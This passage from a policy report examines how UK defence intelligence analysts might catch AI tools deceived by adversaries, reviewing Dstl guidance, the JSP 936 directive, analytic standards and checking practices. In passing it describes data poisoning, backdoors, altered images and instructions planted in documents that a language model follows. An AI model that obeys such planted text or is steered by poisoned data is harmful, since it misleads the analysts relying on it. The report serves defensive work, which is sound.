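But recognition works by matching a scene to past experience, and a good deception provides the match. Magruder's principle is advice on how to exploit this. Deception also spoils the feedback that experts need. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environments" for settings where people learn the wrong lessons. Their example is an early 20th-century doctor who often predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true.

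The Blue force at Zhurihe had a similar experience when the guns it fired on appeared to be destroyed. If the controllers had not stopped the exercise, Blue's crews might have concluded they were excellent at finding artillery. Real analysts may never learn that a decoy fooled them, but they remember the decoys they spot, so their confidence can grow faster than their skill. An adversary can also raise that confidence by planting several reports that agree, because people tend to feel surer when information is consistent, even if it is poor.

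The objections to intuition are strongest when an analyst senses that a scene is normal, since a deceiver wants to create that impression. A feeling that something is wrong deserves more attention, and acting on it may only require a second look. But someone like Angleton would have that feeling about nearly everything, so a service still needs to find out whose suspicions turn out to be right.

### The eight principles and a decoy detector

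If a team of imagery analysts were adopting a tool that flags suspected decoys, then under Dstl's first principle, "Teach analysts to help themselves", the analysts would help decide how to judge it. They would know, for example, that missing a decoy might waste a missile, while dismissing a real gun as a decoy might leave it free to kill someone.

The second, "Start your knowledge work", is the longest, with twelve steps. The team would begin by asking the commanders who use its analysis what they need to decide. It would then look for conflicts between the people involved. For example, the supplier might want to show how many decoys the tool finds, while the analysts want fewer false alarms. Dstl also recommends asking about a software provider's political views, declared and undeclared, and what else it has a stake in.

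The most valuable step is to ask where the training pictures came from. A collection of known decoys contains only those that somebody detected. Any that fooled everyone may also be in the training data, labelled as real guns. The tool would then learn to recognise clumsy decoys and treat good ones as genuine. The crime figures have the same problem, because they omit prevented crimes. More data from the same source would not fix it.

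For "Talk to systems experts", the team would map how the new tool connects to the old ones. An older detector might pass on only the vehicles it recognises, so a gun under netting would never reach the decoy tool. Dstl also suggests checking whether names are misleading. A green box marked "genuine" would mislead analysts if the tool had only found no signs of a fake.

"Define the taskflow" involves cognitive task analysis, which means interviewing experts to identify the cues, expectations and decision points behind their judgements. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021) reports interviews of this kind with six defence intelligence analysts. An interviewer might ask an interpreter to describe how they spotted a decoy, and learn that they always look at the wheel tracks before the gun. A tool that cropped its pictures tightly around the gun would then cut out the tracks,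 which are the best evidence.

"Understand research ethics" and "NASA Task Load Index", a workload questionnaire, cover research on the analysts. The team would seek ethical approval early and assure analysts that the questionnaire was not a review of their performance, because an analyst who fears blame is unlikely to admit that they passed a decoy as real. If the analysts then reported a lighter workload, the tool might be helping them, or they might have stopped checking its output.

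Under "Trust and transparency", the display would show why the tool flagged a vehicle, perhaps because its engine was cold or it had left no tracks. The analyst could then check that feature in the image. This is sensible, but people can also trust explanations more than they should, as they did with the random highlighting in Lai and Tan's experiment.

Finally, "Experimentation in naturalistic settings" means testing the tool with real users on real problems, getting their feedback and testing again. A field trial could show that the flags arrive too late to be useful, which a laboratory test might miss. But users can't report decoys that neither they nor the tool noticed.

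### What the guide offers against deception

Dstl's guide explicitly mentions deception only once, in a bracketed comment that working out what could make the process of knowing fail is also very important for people looking at deception. Elsewhere, Dstl lists corrupted data and misinformation among the possible causes of failure. It advises teams to ask where a dataset came from, why it was produced, whether it is what it is claimed to be and whether anyone has "gamed" it. It also advises them to look for people who might distort the team's knowledge from a distance.

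These questions are most useful against poisoned training data and planted sources. An analyst who asked who had produced a Pravda network page, and why, would have good reason to discard it. The questions help less with hidden instructions, because a team can know that a document came from an adversary and still give it to a language model that follows an instruction planted in the text.

When a scene is staged, analysts have to question the scene as well as the image file. At Rabta, the origin of the images would have raised no suspicion, so the useful question was why there was a fire.

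Dstl had already covered some technical attacks in another biscuit book, *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), which explains how to gather evidence that a system deserves trust. The book warns of backdoors planted through training data and of inputs altered too slightly for people to notice. It recommends using training data only from trustworthy sources, searching finished models for backdoors, monitoring systems in use, and "red teaming", in which people deliberately try to break the system.

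The 2021 guide also advises checking whether backup systems share a weakness, such as the same training data. This matters for a decoy team because two detectors trained on the same photographs may give matching results that are not independent evidence.

The 2021 guide is mainly about testing the technology, and the 2023 guide mainly about supporting the analyst. Neither works through a case in which an adversary deceives the tool to mislead the analyst. A team that wanted advice on this would have to combine the two guides itself.

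### Distrust and automation bias

Dstl mostly treats distrust of AI as a problem. If a system doesn't show how it reached an answer, analysts trust it less, "and this slows everything down". Expensive systems that nobody trusts end up unused. Some analysts told Dstl that working with AI felt like "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius". But Dstl doesn't want analysts to trust AI blindly. It accepts that examining AI's answers will take up some of the time AI saves, and thinks this can lead to better decisions.

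There is good evidence that unnecessary distrust is a problem. In Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, it caused many more errors than over-reliance did. But when an adversary has deceived the tool, an analyst's distrust may be the only thing that prevents an error.

The guide never uses the terms "automation bias", "over-reliance" or "complacency". In the closest passage, Dstl warns that people may get bored if technology is too helpful, but its concern is that they may then describe their experience inaccurately to researchers.

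This omission matters more now that analysts use generative AI. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. It also warns that generative models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses.

Dstl's view of bias may help explain the gap. Dstl argues that telling analysts about their biases is of little use unless someone can establish the right answer and how far off they were. It compares bias research to a boss who sends someone to sail to a secret beach. The boss says the sailor landed in the wrong place and recommends more sleep, better glasses and allowing for storms, but the sailor still doesn't know where the beach is.

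That is a fair objection to many bias experiments, since intelligence analysts often never learn the right answer. It is much less convincing for automation bias, because a manager can find out that analysts never open the images a decoy detector did not flag, even without knowing whether any of those images contains a decoy.

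## What do UK defence policy and intelligence standards require?

The Ministry of Defence requires teams that build or use military AI to work out how an adversary could attack or mislead it. Professional standards require intelligence analysts to use all the relevant information and to show what evidence supports each judgement. These rules protect fairly well against poisoned training data but poorly against staged scenes. The ministry recommends, but does not require, that an expert re-examine an AI tool's output, which is the check most likely to reveal that the tool has been deceived.

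### Who governs what

The Ministry of Defence governs AI in the armed forces and in its own civilian organisations. According to its AI strategy, AI in defence has no single overall owner. Head Office sets policy, and the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit and the Defence AI Centre keep the work coherent.

The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) leads on analytical standards across government. The government created the role in response to the Butler Review of 2004, which found that several key judgements about Iraqi weapons had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence. Under PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, the Common Analytical Standards apply to every member of the government's Intelligence Analysis Profession who does all-source assessment, whatever their department.

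An all-source analyst at the Ministry of Defence may therefore have to follow both sets of rules. The ministry's AI policy applies to its own staff, so it doesn't bind an analyst at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

### The ministry's directive

The Ministry of Defence sets out its main AI rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936 Part 1, version 1.1, November 2024). In this document, "must" marks a compulsory requirement, while "should" marks good practice that staff have to consider and apply as far as possible (preface, paragraph 3).

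Teams may adapt even compulsory requirements that they can't meet, if they assess and manage the extra risk (17–18). The cover note describes much of the directive as an "aiming point", since many of the supporting tools don't exist yet.

The directive covers software that recognises objects in surveillance imagery, and AI that supports decisions (11). It excludes common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when the material they produce is low-risk. An assessment of an adversary's missiles is not low-risk, so using Copilot to draft one would probably bring it into scope. The directive also excludes openly available search engines, regardless of risk. This leaves a gap, because planted web pages can reach analysts through search. However, the ministry adds that users remain responsible for checking what such software produces.

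The directive is based on five compulsory ethical principles (49). Human-centricity means assessing a system's good and bad effects on people. Responsibility means establishing who answers for the system and how people control it. Understanding means that the relevant people understand the system and its outputs well enough for their roles. Bias and harm mitigation means acting early to reduce unintended biases and harms. Reliability means showing that the system is reliable, robust and secure, including against adversaries (73).

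The more detailed provisions that matter most to analysts are a mixture of requirements and recommendations:

| Subject | Compulsory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Identify AI-based systems, and state when AI has helped to make a product (39, 40) | Identify other sources of information when AI advises an operator (42) |
| Human control | Set out where people are involved and who is accountable (58); analyse how people and AI divide the work (125) | Have an expert check AI output that supports important or risky decisions (180) |
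| User understanding | Work out how much each group needs to understand (61) | Suit explanations to each group (62); give measures of uncertainty that people can understand (167) |
| Training | Train and supervise staff until they are competent (185) | Consider users' need to calibrate their trust in the system (130) |
| Adversarial threats | Analyse threats and put safeguards in place (79, 80); cover data poisoning and misleading inputs (196, 197) | Reduce the openings for attack as far as practicable (81) |
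| Assurance | Test the system at the edges of its intended conditions and beyond them (170, 171, 209); monitor its performance in use (180) | Give evidence that the testing was sufficient (173) |

The rules on human control determine who is accountable for a mistake, but they don't prevent it if that person sees the same false label as everyone else. The ministry accepts that nobody may be able to explain how a model reached a particular answer, and relies on testing to establish the overall risk (60). Testing is a reasonable approach to ordinary errors, but it helps much less when an adversary has chosen which answers will be wrong.

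In paragraph 129, the ministry calls it "essential" for training to include unusual cases that stress people and machines and make them fall back on other ways of working. This is good preparation for working with a tool that has been deceived, but the paragraph uses neither "must" nor "should", so it is unclear whether such training is required.

### How far the directive covers deception

UK defence specialists knew by 2018 that an opponent might deliberately try to deceive AI, and might use AI to control the deception. *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) listed this among the difficulties AI would face in defence.

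The directive is strongest on poisoned data. If an imagery team buys a tool that recognises vehicles, somebody must establish and document where all the training and test data came from, partly to make sure no adversary has planted vulnerabilities in it (202). The team must also consider whether the AI could be "induced to provide an incorrect output due to a misleading input" (197). That clearly covers an image file altered to make the tool mislabel it. It probably also covers physical decoys, such as a rubber gun, although the ministry doesn't mention them.

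It doesn't fit the staged fire at Rabta, where even a correct label would have misled the analyst. Teams could pass every test of the tool's accuracy without asking why an adversary might want them to see a fire.

The rules on monitoring have a similar weakness. Teams must define the conditions in which a tool works acceptably and check that it stays within them (177, 179). Snow might take a tool tested on summer pictures outside those conditions, and an analyst could see the snow. But a good decoy looks like the vehicles in the tool's ordinary pictures, so the conditions seem unchanged. Teams must also monitor the tool's performance, but they can only count its mistakes if they eventually find out which objects were decoys.

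The ministry also accepts that some systems can tolerate some wrong outputs (207), and that a tool replacing human judgement may only have to be no riskier than the people it replaces (208). Suppose the vehicle tool and the analysts each miss ten launchers in every hundred, so the tool passes that comparison. An adversary might then find netting that always hides a launcher from the tool, and use it on all its important launchers.

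The ministry suggests that rare objects may need to appear more often in the training data than they do in reality, so that a model learns to recognise them (157). This is sensible, but it can make the model's scores misleading. Suppose half the vehicles in a decoy detector's training pictures are decoys, but only one in 20 in the field is. If the detector's scores are accurate for the training mix, a score of 80% means that the picture multiplies the odds of a decoy by four. The odds in the field start at 1 to 19, so they rise to 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%. An analyst who took the 80% literally would greatly overestimate the chance of a decoy. Engineers can correct the score if they know the base rate in the field, but the adversary can change that rate by putting out more decoys.

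### From the directive to daily work

The Ministry of Defence calls JSP 936 Part 1 its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. Version 1.1 is dated 1 November 2024 in *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. The ministry has promised to review the policy at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026.

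The ministry planned to develop Part 2, which contains the guidance, during 2024 and gave its own teams preliminary guidance in the meantime. *The UK's AI Principles*, a page on a military AI ethics website, recommends that project teams look through a library of earlier cases and then try a five-question primer in Part 2. The library may not be open to the public, and the preliminary guidance was internal, so outsiders can't easily judge how well this material covers deception.

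The Defence AI Centre has also published an AI Practitioner's Handbook. *AI and Defence*, by the lawyer Tom Whittaker, describes its templates for "model cards", short documents that record a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. "System cards" do the same for the whole system around the model. The handbook treats assurance as a continuing cycle of gathering evidence, testing and monitoring. Its legal and ethical section was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

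A model card that listed the kinds of decoy that had fooled the tool could help an analyst, but it would also help whoever makes the decoys. Under the directive, teams must consider security when they explain a system, and if they can't show people everything, they should find another way to give them enough understanding (64). For example, an analyst without access to the full card might at least be warned not to rely on the tool for certain vehicles.

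The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is the best public account of what has happened in practice. It summarises statements from the Responsible AI Senior Officers, who oversee AI in each part of defence. Seventeen organisations, including the Army, the Royal Navy and Dstl, had appointed one. Over half of the ministry's organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a few had set up dedicated AI centres. A minority weren't yet using AI.

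The ministry describes its progress as "at a formative stage". In their statements, all the senior officers named a shortage of qualified and experienced people as the biggest challenge. This shortage matters for deception because the directive relies on experts to analyse threats and check important outputs. The work of turning general policy into usable guidance for particular tools was also unfinished.

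The report is a self-assessment, so it shows that the organisations have appointed people and created processes, but not whether those processes work. The ministry doesn't say how many tools have been tested or how often the tests found a problem. The report discusses legal, safety and ethical risks, but not the risk that an adversary might deceive a tool.

Independent researchers have also found the directive hard to apply. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, an AI-generated summary, describes a 2026 review by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow that identified eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence and how people interact with AI, and concluded that the directive needs better supporting methods and guidance. Civilian bodies have a similar problem. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examined 37 UK and EU documents on AI assurance and found that the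 documents call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to suppliers and public bodies.

Meanwhile, the Ministry of Defence wants its staff to use AI much more. *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to all staff from the Defence Secretary, John Healey, and other leaders, announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce. One of the taskforce's four tasks is to establish AI systems that combine and process intelligence quickly "with a high degree of assurance". The letter also called for a cultural shift "away from scepticism and occasional use of AI".

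The scepticism they meant is probably reluctance to use AI at all, rather than doubt about a particular answer. But a junior analyst whose line manager has set them a new AI objective might not see the difference. The letter mentions neither JSP 936 nor the deception of AI tools, though it promises a regular assessment of adversaries' AI capabilities and doctrine.

### The analysts' own standards

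The eight Common Analytical Standards require assessments to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. PHIA (2025) explains that "comprehensive" means using all available and relevant sources, and that "auditable" means giving full references so that readers can see the evidence behind a judgement. Organisations can add detail to suit their needs.

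None of the eight standards mentions AI or deception, but some help with both. An auditable assessment can't cite only a chatbot's summary. The analyst has to trace the claim to an actual report, and might then notice that the report is missing a paragraph or comes from a propaganda site. Independence means freedom from "external and/or political influence". An adversary who shapes a tool's output is an external influence, though the standard seems to be aimed at pressure on the analyst.

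Comprehensiveness can also be a reason to use AI. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) argues that if AI demonstrably finds things that other methods can't, analysts who choose not to use it will breach this standard. That is a fair warning, given the volume of material. But the argument could make it harder to switch off a tool that somebody suspects an adversary has deceived, because switching it off would leave thousands of reports unread. The standard requires analysts to use relevant information, and a deceived tool's output may not count as relevant.

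### What analysts and senior officials want to know

Hughes and colleagues studied how analysts should tell ministers and senior officials about AI-enriched intelligence. They wrote the study for the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces all-source assessments for the government, commissioned it.

The centre had already studied trust from the analyst's side in a December 2022 report by Anna Knack, Richard Carter and Alexander Babuta. Hughes and colleagues summarise the report as saying that AI is likely to be most useful for processing, triaging and prioritising large volumes of data. In UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, Knack explains that the difficulty is giving analysts the right amount of technical information about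 a model's performance, so that they keep an appropriate level of trust in it. A tool misled by deception would be hardest to notice in triage, because analysts may never see the reports it ranked low.

In the 2024 study, 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials took part in interviews and focus groups. The researchers also ran a tabletop exercise on election security, in which 16 senior officials from across government had to make decisions using invented but technically plausible outputs from a machine learning classifier.

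The officials examined the AI-enriched intelligence much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. They were all uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and wanted corroboration from open or secret sources that people could understand. Only a minority asked for more technical detail, such as how the models had been trained. Those who knew about AI led the discussion, which shut others out of parts of it. One participant admitted knowing too little about AI to feel able to decide anything.

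The officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes. They thought it could trigger an investigation or show where to look next, but they would not take high-stakes action based on AI alone.

This caution is sensible for ordinary errors. A classifier can learn to recognise a launcher from labelled pictures, but explaining why the launcher is there takes knowledge that isn't in the image. The distinction is less reassuring in cases of deception, because the adversary may have faked the event itself. At Zhurihe, the Blue force wrongly believed that there were guns in the desert. At Rabta there really was a fire, and only its cause was false, so the officials' caution would have been more useful there.

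Corroboration also has limits, because an adversary who fools an AI tool can also deceive a source that doesn't use AI. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a launcher is at a site. An AI tool and a human source would each report a launcher 80% of the time when one is there and 10% of the time when none is. A report from the tool raises the probability to 47%, and an independent report from the human source then raises it to 88%. But if the adversary who fooled the tool also fed the story to the source, the second report adds nothing, and the probability stays at 47% or lower.

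The exercise involved one scenario and only 16 people, who knew researchers were watching them. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed the participants' behaviour. The researchers don't report testing whether the officials could tell a right output from a wrong one, so the exercise is better evidence of what officials ask for than of how well they judge outputs. It is still unusually relevant because the participants might have to act on such intelligence.

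### One rating for many kinds of doubt

Hughes and colleagues propose giving less technical detail at each stage between the model and the minister. An analyst would start with details such as error rates and the origin of the training data, and summarise them as the model's accuracy and its past consistency. The analyst would then combine these into one "statistical confidence" rating. That rating would help determine the analyst's overall confidence and the choice of words from PHIA's Probability Yardstick, a standard vocabulary for expressing likelihood.

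A busy minister needs a rating this simple, but it is based on past accuracy and consistency. An adversary may have waited for the tool to earn a good record before deceiving it, in which case the rating would be highest when the deception began. An analyst who suspected this would do better to state the suspicion separately than to lower the rating slightly, because a minister can't tell from a slightly lower rating that someone may be manipulating the evidence.

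Hughes and colleagues excluded adversarial attacks and tampering from their study and recommended that future research examine them. They discuss adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on deliberately misleading inputs, but mainly to make the model more robust and less biased. They also cite research in which 91% of machine learning models got worse over time as new data became less like the training data. This ordinary decline could hide a deception, because a team that saw its tool's accuracy fall might retrain it without asking whether an adversary was responsible.

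### The six recommendations

Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations:

1. PHIA should write guidance on communicating the uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence, with standard terms and a threshold for telling decision-makers that analysts used AI.
2. Assessments should stay readable for non-specialists, with technical detail available on request.
3. The UK Intelligence Assessment Academy should find out what training analysts need, and help to develop it.
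4. National security decision-makers and their staff should get basic briefings on AI and how organisations check it.
5. Experts should offer short, optional briefings just before high-stakes meetings that depend on AI-enriched intelligence.
6. The government should create a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence analysis and assessment.

The threshold in the first recommendation could conflict with the ministry's directive. Hughes and colleagues think analysts needn't label minor uses of AI, since the label may only distract the reader, but the ministry requires a label on any product that AI helped to make. The stricter rule would help if someone discovered that an adversary had deceived a tool, because the office could use the labels to look for assessments that might need correcting. For that to work well, the label would have to name the tool and its version,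 which the ministry doesn't require.

Some later work in defence resembles these recommendations, although it doesn't show that the wider intelligence community has adopted them. The handbook's model cards would give specialists some of the detail described in the second recommendation. In their 2025 statements, the senior officers emphasised training for senior leaders, which is similar to the fourth recommendation's emphasis on training for decision-makers.

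Accreditation is the most ambitious proposal. When Hughes and colleagues wrote, the UK government had no agreed minimum technical standards for its AI systems and no process for accrediting them. Under their plan, a system would have to meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and have a record of its biases and what its makers had done about them. Each organisation would then test whether the system suited a particular problem. For example, a tool that was good at finding tanks in the desert would not automatically be approved for finding them in a forest. The organisation would also need accreditation for its testing process.

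This could identify a badly protected tool before analysts use it. It could also make them trust the tool too much, much as the West Point cadets relied more on an AI they believed had been extensively tested.

In the June 2026 letter, the defence leaders promised only to explore, with the AI Security Institute, ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". The plan isn't specific to intelligence, but a quick test that a service could repeat would suit deception analysis better than a one-off certificate, because an adversary can change its decoys soon after a tool passes.

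## Which working practices help an analyst catch a deceived tool?

The best way to catch a deceived tool is probably to check its output against a second source that the adversary would have had to deceive separately. Analysts who record their own judgement before they see the tool's should also be less likely to miss something just because the tool missed it. Explanations and uncertainty displays look like weaker checks, because a tool fooled by a good decoy can still report high confidence and give a sensible reason for its answer.

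These conclusions rest more on reasoning about how deceptions work than on experiments, which have mostly tested the practices against ordinary mistakes. Some tests used fake reviews or altered videos made to fool people, but nobody was trying to fool the AI.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The analyst looks at an image, records what is in it and how sure they are, and only then opens the tool's output. If they change their answer, they record that too. This guards against automation bias, especially the habit of barely looking at an image in which the tool has marked nothing. The records can also show, for example, that analysts and the tool have started to disagree about one type of vehicle, which gives the office a reason to find out why.

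The evidence for answering before seeing the AI's answer is encouraging but indirect. In Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, people who had already answered correctly usually kept their answer when the AI was wrong, but that doesn't show how many would have been right if they had seen the AI's answer first.

When an analyst and the tool disagree, an office might ask a second analyst, who has seen neither answer, to decide. Berger's figures suggest that this helps with ordinary errors but could make matters worse with a deceived tool. When the AI was right in a disagreement, a fresh judge was correct more often than the original one (71% against 34%), but when the AI was wrong, the fresh judge was correct less often (47% against 80%). By these figures, the fresh judge is the better choice only if the AI is right in at least 47% of disagreements. A deceived tool may well be wrong in most disagreements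 about the objects an adversary has faked, so collecting more information would be safer than relying on a second analyst's decision.

Judging every image first would take most of the time the tool saves, but an office could do it for a sample. Suppose the tool passes 1,000 images a day as empty, and ten of them contain a launcher. An analyst who examines 50 of the images at random, and would spot 70% of the launchers in them, has about a 30% chance of finding at least one launcher that day and an 83% chance over five days. If the adversary hides only one launcher a day, the five-day chance falls to about 16%. The sample should therefore favour places where a launcher would matter most.

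### A source the adversary would have to deceive separately

Two tools that agree may share a sensor, training data or a supplier, and anything they share gives an adversary a way to fool both at once. The table gives a rough idea of which second sources would expose which deceptions, based on how each deception works rather than on test results.

| Second source | Would it expose a rubber decoy? | An altered image file? | Poisoned training data? |
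|---|---|---|---|
| Another supplier's tool reading the same file | Unlikely | Possibly | Probably, if it learnt from different data |
| The same tool reading a new photograph from the service's own satellite | Unlikely | Probably | Unlikely |
| Analysts reading radar images without AI | Probably, unless the decoy copies a gun's radar signature | Probably | Probably |
| An agent who can visit the site | Probably | Probably | Probably |

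The value of a second report depends on how often the same decoy would also fool the second source. Suppose that source reports a gun 80% of the time when the gun is real. If the decoy fools it 10% of the time, its report multiplies the odds of a real gun by eight. If the decoy fools it 40% of the time, the report only doubles the odds, and at 80% the report leaves them unchanged.

People are bad at allowing for this overlap. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people using analysis of competing hypotheses rated two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as though they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. Reminding analysts that two tools share a camera may therefore not be enough, and combining the tools' results into one line on the display might work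 better.

The main drawback is that collecting from a new source takes time and may put an agent or a pilot at risk. In 1962 the best independent source on San Cristóbal was a spy plane that officials were afraid to send.

### Tracing a claim to its origin

To check provenance, an analyst follows a claim in the tool's output back to the original report, image or web page, and asks who produced it and how they could have known. This can expose planted web pages and summaries distorted by hidden instructions. It can also reveal that several reports came from the same person.

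Four of the six Defence Intelligence analysts interviewed for *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* described keeping an audit trail to the source reporting. The study examined how analysts work, so it did not measure how many errors the trail catches.

Reading the originals may also help analysts keep their sense of what is normal, which they need in order to notice anything odd. The same paper considers software that extracts names and places from reports into a database, so that analysts no longer need to read the reports. This would save time, but the analysts would gradually lose that sense. Tracing claims to their source would keep up at least some of the reading.

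Knowing a claim's provenance helps much less when the original source is lying. Significant evidence behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq came from an informant code-named Curveball, who made up claims about Iraq's biological weapons. A perfect audit trail would have led analysts to him without showing that he was lying.

NATO's rating system partly addresses this problem by rating a source's reliability with a letter and the information's credibility with a number. Karvetski and Mandel cite an unpublished survey of 82 intelligence experts, who on average gave A1 information, the top rating, a 93% chance of being true. They gave F3 information, which is "possibly true" and comes from a source whose reliability nobody can judge, a 53% chance. An office could rate AI tools the same way, giving an F to any tool whose training data nobody can account for. But a tool that had been right for months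 might already have an A when an adversary deceived it.

Tracing every claim would take too long. It makes sense to start with the claims that would change the conclusion if they were false.

### Showing how sure the tool is

*Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) reviews research on how AI tools should communicate uncertainty to analysts. Uncertainty can come from randomness in the data, such as noise in a blurred photograph, or from gaps in what the model has learnt, perhaps because its training pictures did not include a certain launcher. A display that distinguished the two could help an analyst decide whether to look for a clearer picture or ask a specialist.

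Displays of an AI system's uncertainty seem to help with ordinary errors. Dreslin and Baweja describe 2020 work by Siegling in which people lost less trust after a system failed if it had displayed its uncertainty, and were more aware of its limitations. But in a 2025 comparison, Dhami and others found that intelligence analysts interpreted uncertainty inconsistently whether it was presented in words or pictures, though they were slightly more sensitive to words. Dreslin and Baweja also designed an interview study of how analysts use this information, but had not carried it out when they published.

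An uncertainty display is less likely to expose deception, because the tool can label a good decoy with high confidence. The display might flag a clumsy decoy, but it could also help a good one escape notice, because analysts who save time by checking only the doubtful labels would never check it.

### Explanations and second thoughts

The Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), which the UK's intelligence agencies partly fund, has paid for research on how AI tools should explain their answers. *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis* (Baber, McCormick and Apperley, 2021) argues that a successful explanation depends on both sides agreeing which features matter and why, and that this agreement depends on each side's knowledge and experience. If a tool labels a vehicle a decoy because its engine is cold, an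 experienced interpreter knows that a parked gun also has a cold engine, while a novice may notice only that the tool gave a reason.

CREST's *Why AI systems need to explain themselves* adds that an explanation should cover the consequences of a decision. For example, an analyst may need to know that accepting a label would remove a site from the next day's search.

Explanations can persuade people without informing them. Saliency maps highlight what influenced an AI system. Users find these maps intuitive but may misunderstand what the system is doing, according to CREST's *AI and system developers*. Lai and Tan's participants, for example, agreed with the classifier more often even when the display highlighted random words.

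A deceived tool can explain its label accurately and still mislead the analyst. If the tool reports that it recognised a barrel, wheels and a warm engine, the decoy's maker may have copied exactly those features. An explanation is more useful when the adversary has altered the image file instead. If the tool labelled a picture "launcher" because of a patch of empty sky, the analyst has a good reason to reject the label.

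CREST also suggests asking "what if" questions, such as whether a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had spent less. An analyst could cover the gun's barrel in the image and run the tool again. If the label disappears, it depended heavily on the barrel, which a decoy maker can copy with a pipe.

Some interfaces are designed to make people think harder about the AI's answer. Dreslin and Baweja describe a 2020 experiment by Schaekermann and others with an AI assistant that highlighted cases on which experts were likely to disagree and presented arguments for the conflicting answers. Experts reviewed a larger share of the contentious cases than they did with a conventional assistant. How accurately they corrected the AI's labels depended partly on how relevant its arguments were. A decoy detector could show arguments that a gun is real beside arguments that it is fake. But analysts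 would have more to read, and a language model can write a plausible argument that any gun is a decoy.

Another option, showing the AI's answer only to people who ask for it, does not necessarily make them more critical of it. In von Schenk and colleagues' lie-detection experiment, people who paid to see the AI's verdict usually followed its accusations.

A simpler method, which needs no new software, is for analysts to imagine how they would have reacted if the evidence had pointed the other way. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, cite a 1984 experiment in which people who did this became less inclined to dismiss conflicting evidence. An analyst about to accept the label "howitzer" could ask how carefully they would have checked the label "decoy".

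### A matrix with deception in it

Analysis of competing hypotheses requires analysts to compare several explanations, one of which can be that someone is deceiving them. Heuer set out its eight steps in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. The analyst lists the hypotheses and the evidence, then marks each item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. The analyst sets aside evidence that fits all the hypotheses equally well, because it doesn't help choose between them. The most likely hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it. The analyst then checks whether the conclusion depends on a few doubtful items, and lists future observations that would change it.

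In *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer says the list of hypotheses will often include deception and that analysts should not drop a reasonable hypothesis just because they have no evidence for it yet.

Suppose an AI tool labels six howitzers in a field. The analyst considers three explanations:

| Evidence | The guns are real | We are being deceived with decoys | The tool has mislabelled farm machinery |
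|---|---|---|---|
| The tool labels six howitzers | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| An intercepted message says a battery has arrived | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Local accounts post photographs of guns | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Radar shows no supply lorries for three weeks | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| There are no deep wheel tracks | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
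| Items against | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The tool's label fits every explanation, so it can't help distinguish them. The message and the photographs count against an ordinary error by the tool, but not against deception, because an adversary who had set out decoys could easily plant both. Only the absence of lorries and tracks distinguishes decoys from real guns. To fake the traffic of a real battery, the adversary would have to drive heavy vehicles to the site for weeks.

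Evidence is useful when it is much more likely under one explanation than under another. If real guns and decoys would each lead to an intercepted message 60% of the time, the message doesn't change the odds. But if the crew of a real battery would let a message slip only 20% of the time, and a deceiver would arrange for one 80% of the time, intercepting it makes the odds of decoys four times higher.

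However, the matrix is biased towards the deception hypothesis. The method favours whichever hypothesis has the least evidence against it, and hardly any evidence counts against deception because an adversary could have planted almost anything. Angleton could have used such a matrix to support every suspicion of a Soviet plot, whether or not the plot existed.

Base rates help to correct this. Suppose the analyst has ruled out farm machinery, and 5% of the apparent batteries in the area are decoys, so the odds of decoys are 1 to 19. If three weeks without lorries is eight times as likely with decoys as with real guns, the odds rise to 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%. The matrix would already rank decoys first, although the guns are probably real. If the absence of tracks is three times as likely with decoys, the probability rises to about 56%. This second figure assumes the two clues are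 independent, which they might not be if hard ground both hid the tracks and kept the lorries' route off the radar images.

Software can do the same arithmetic for many more clues. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) describes a prototype that generates rival hypotheses and builds a Bayesian network, a model that updates the probability of each hypothesis as evidence arrives. *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework* (McNaught, 2011) found that such methods performed better when they used negative evidence, such as the missing lorries, as well as what observers had seen. These methods are designed for deliberate deception, but someone must still estimate how an adversary would behave.

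### Does the method work?

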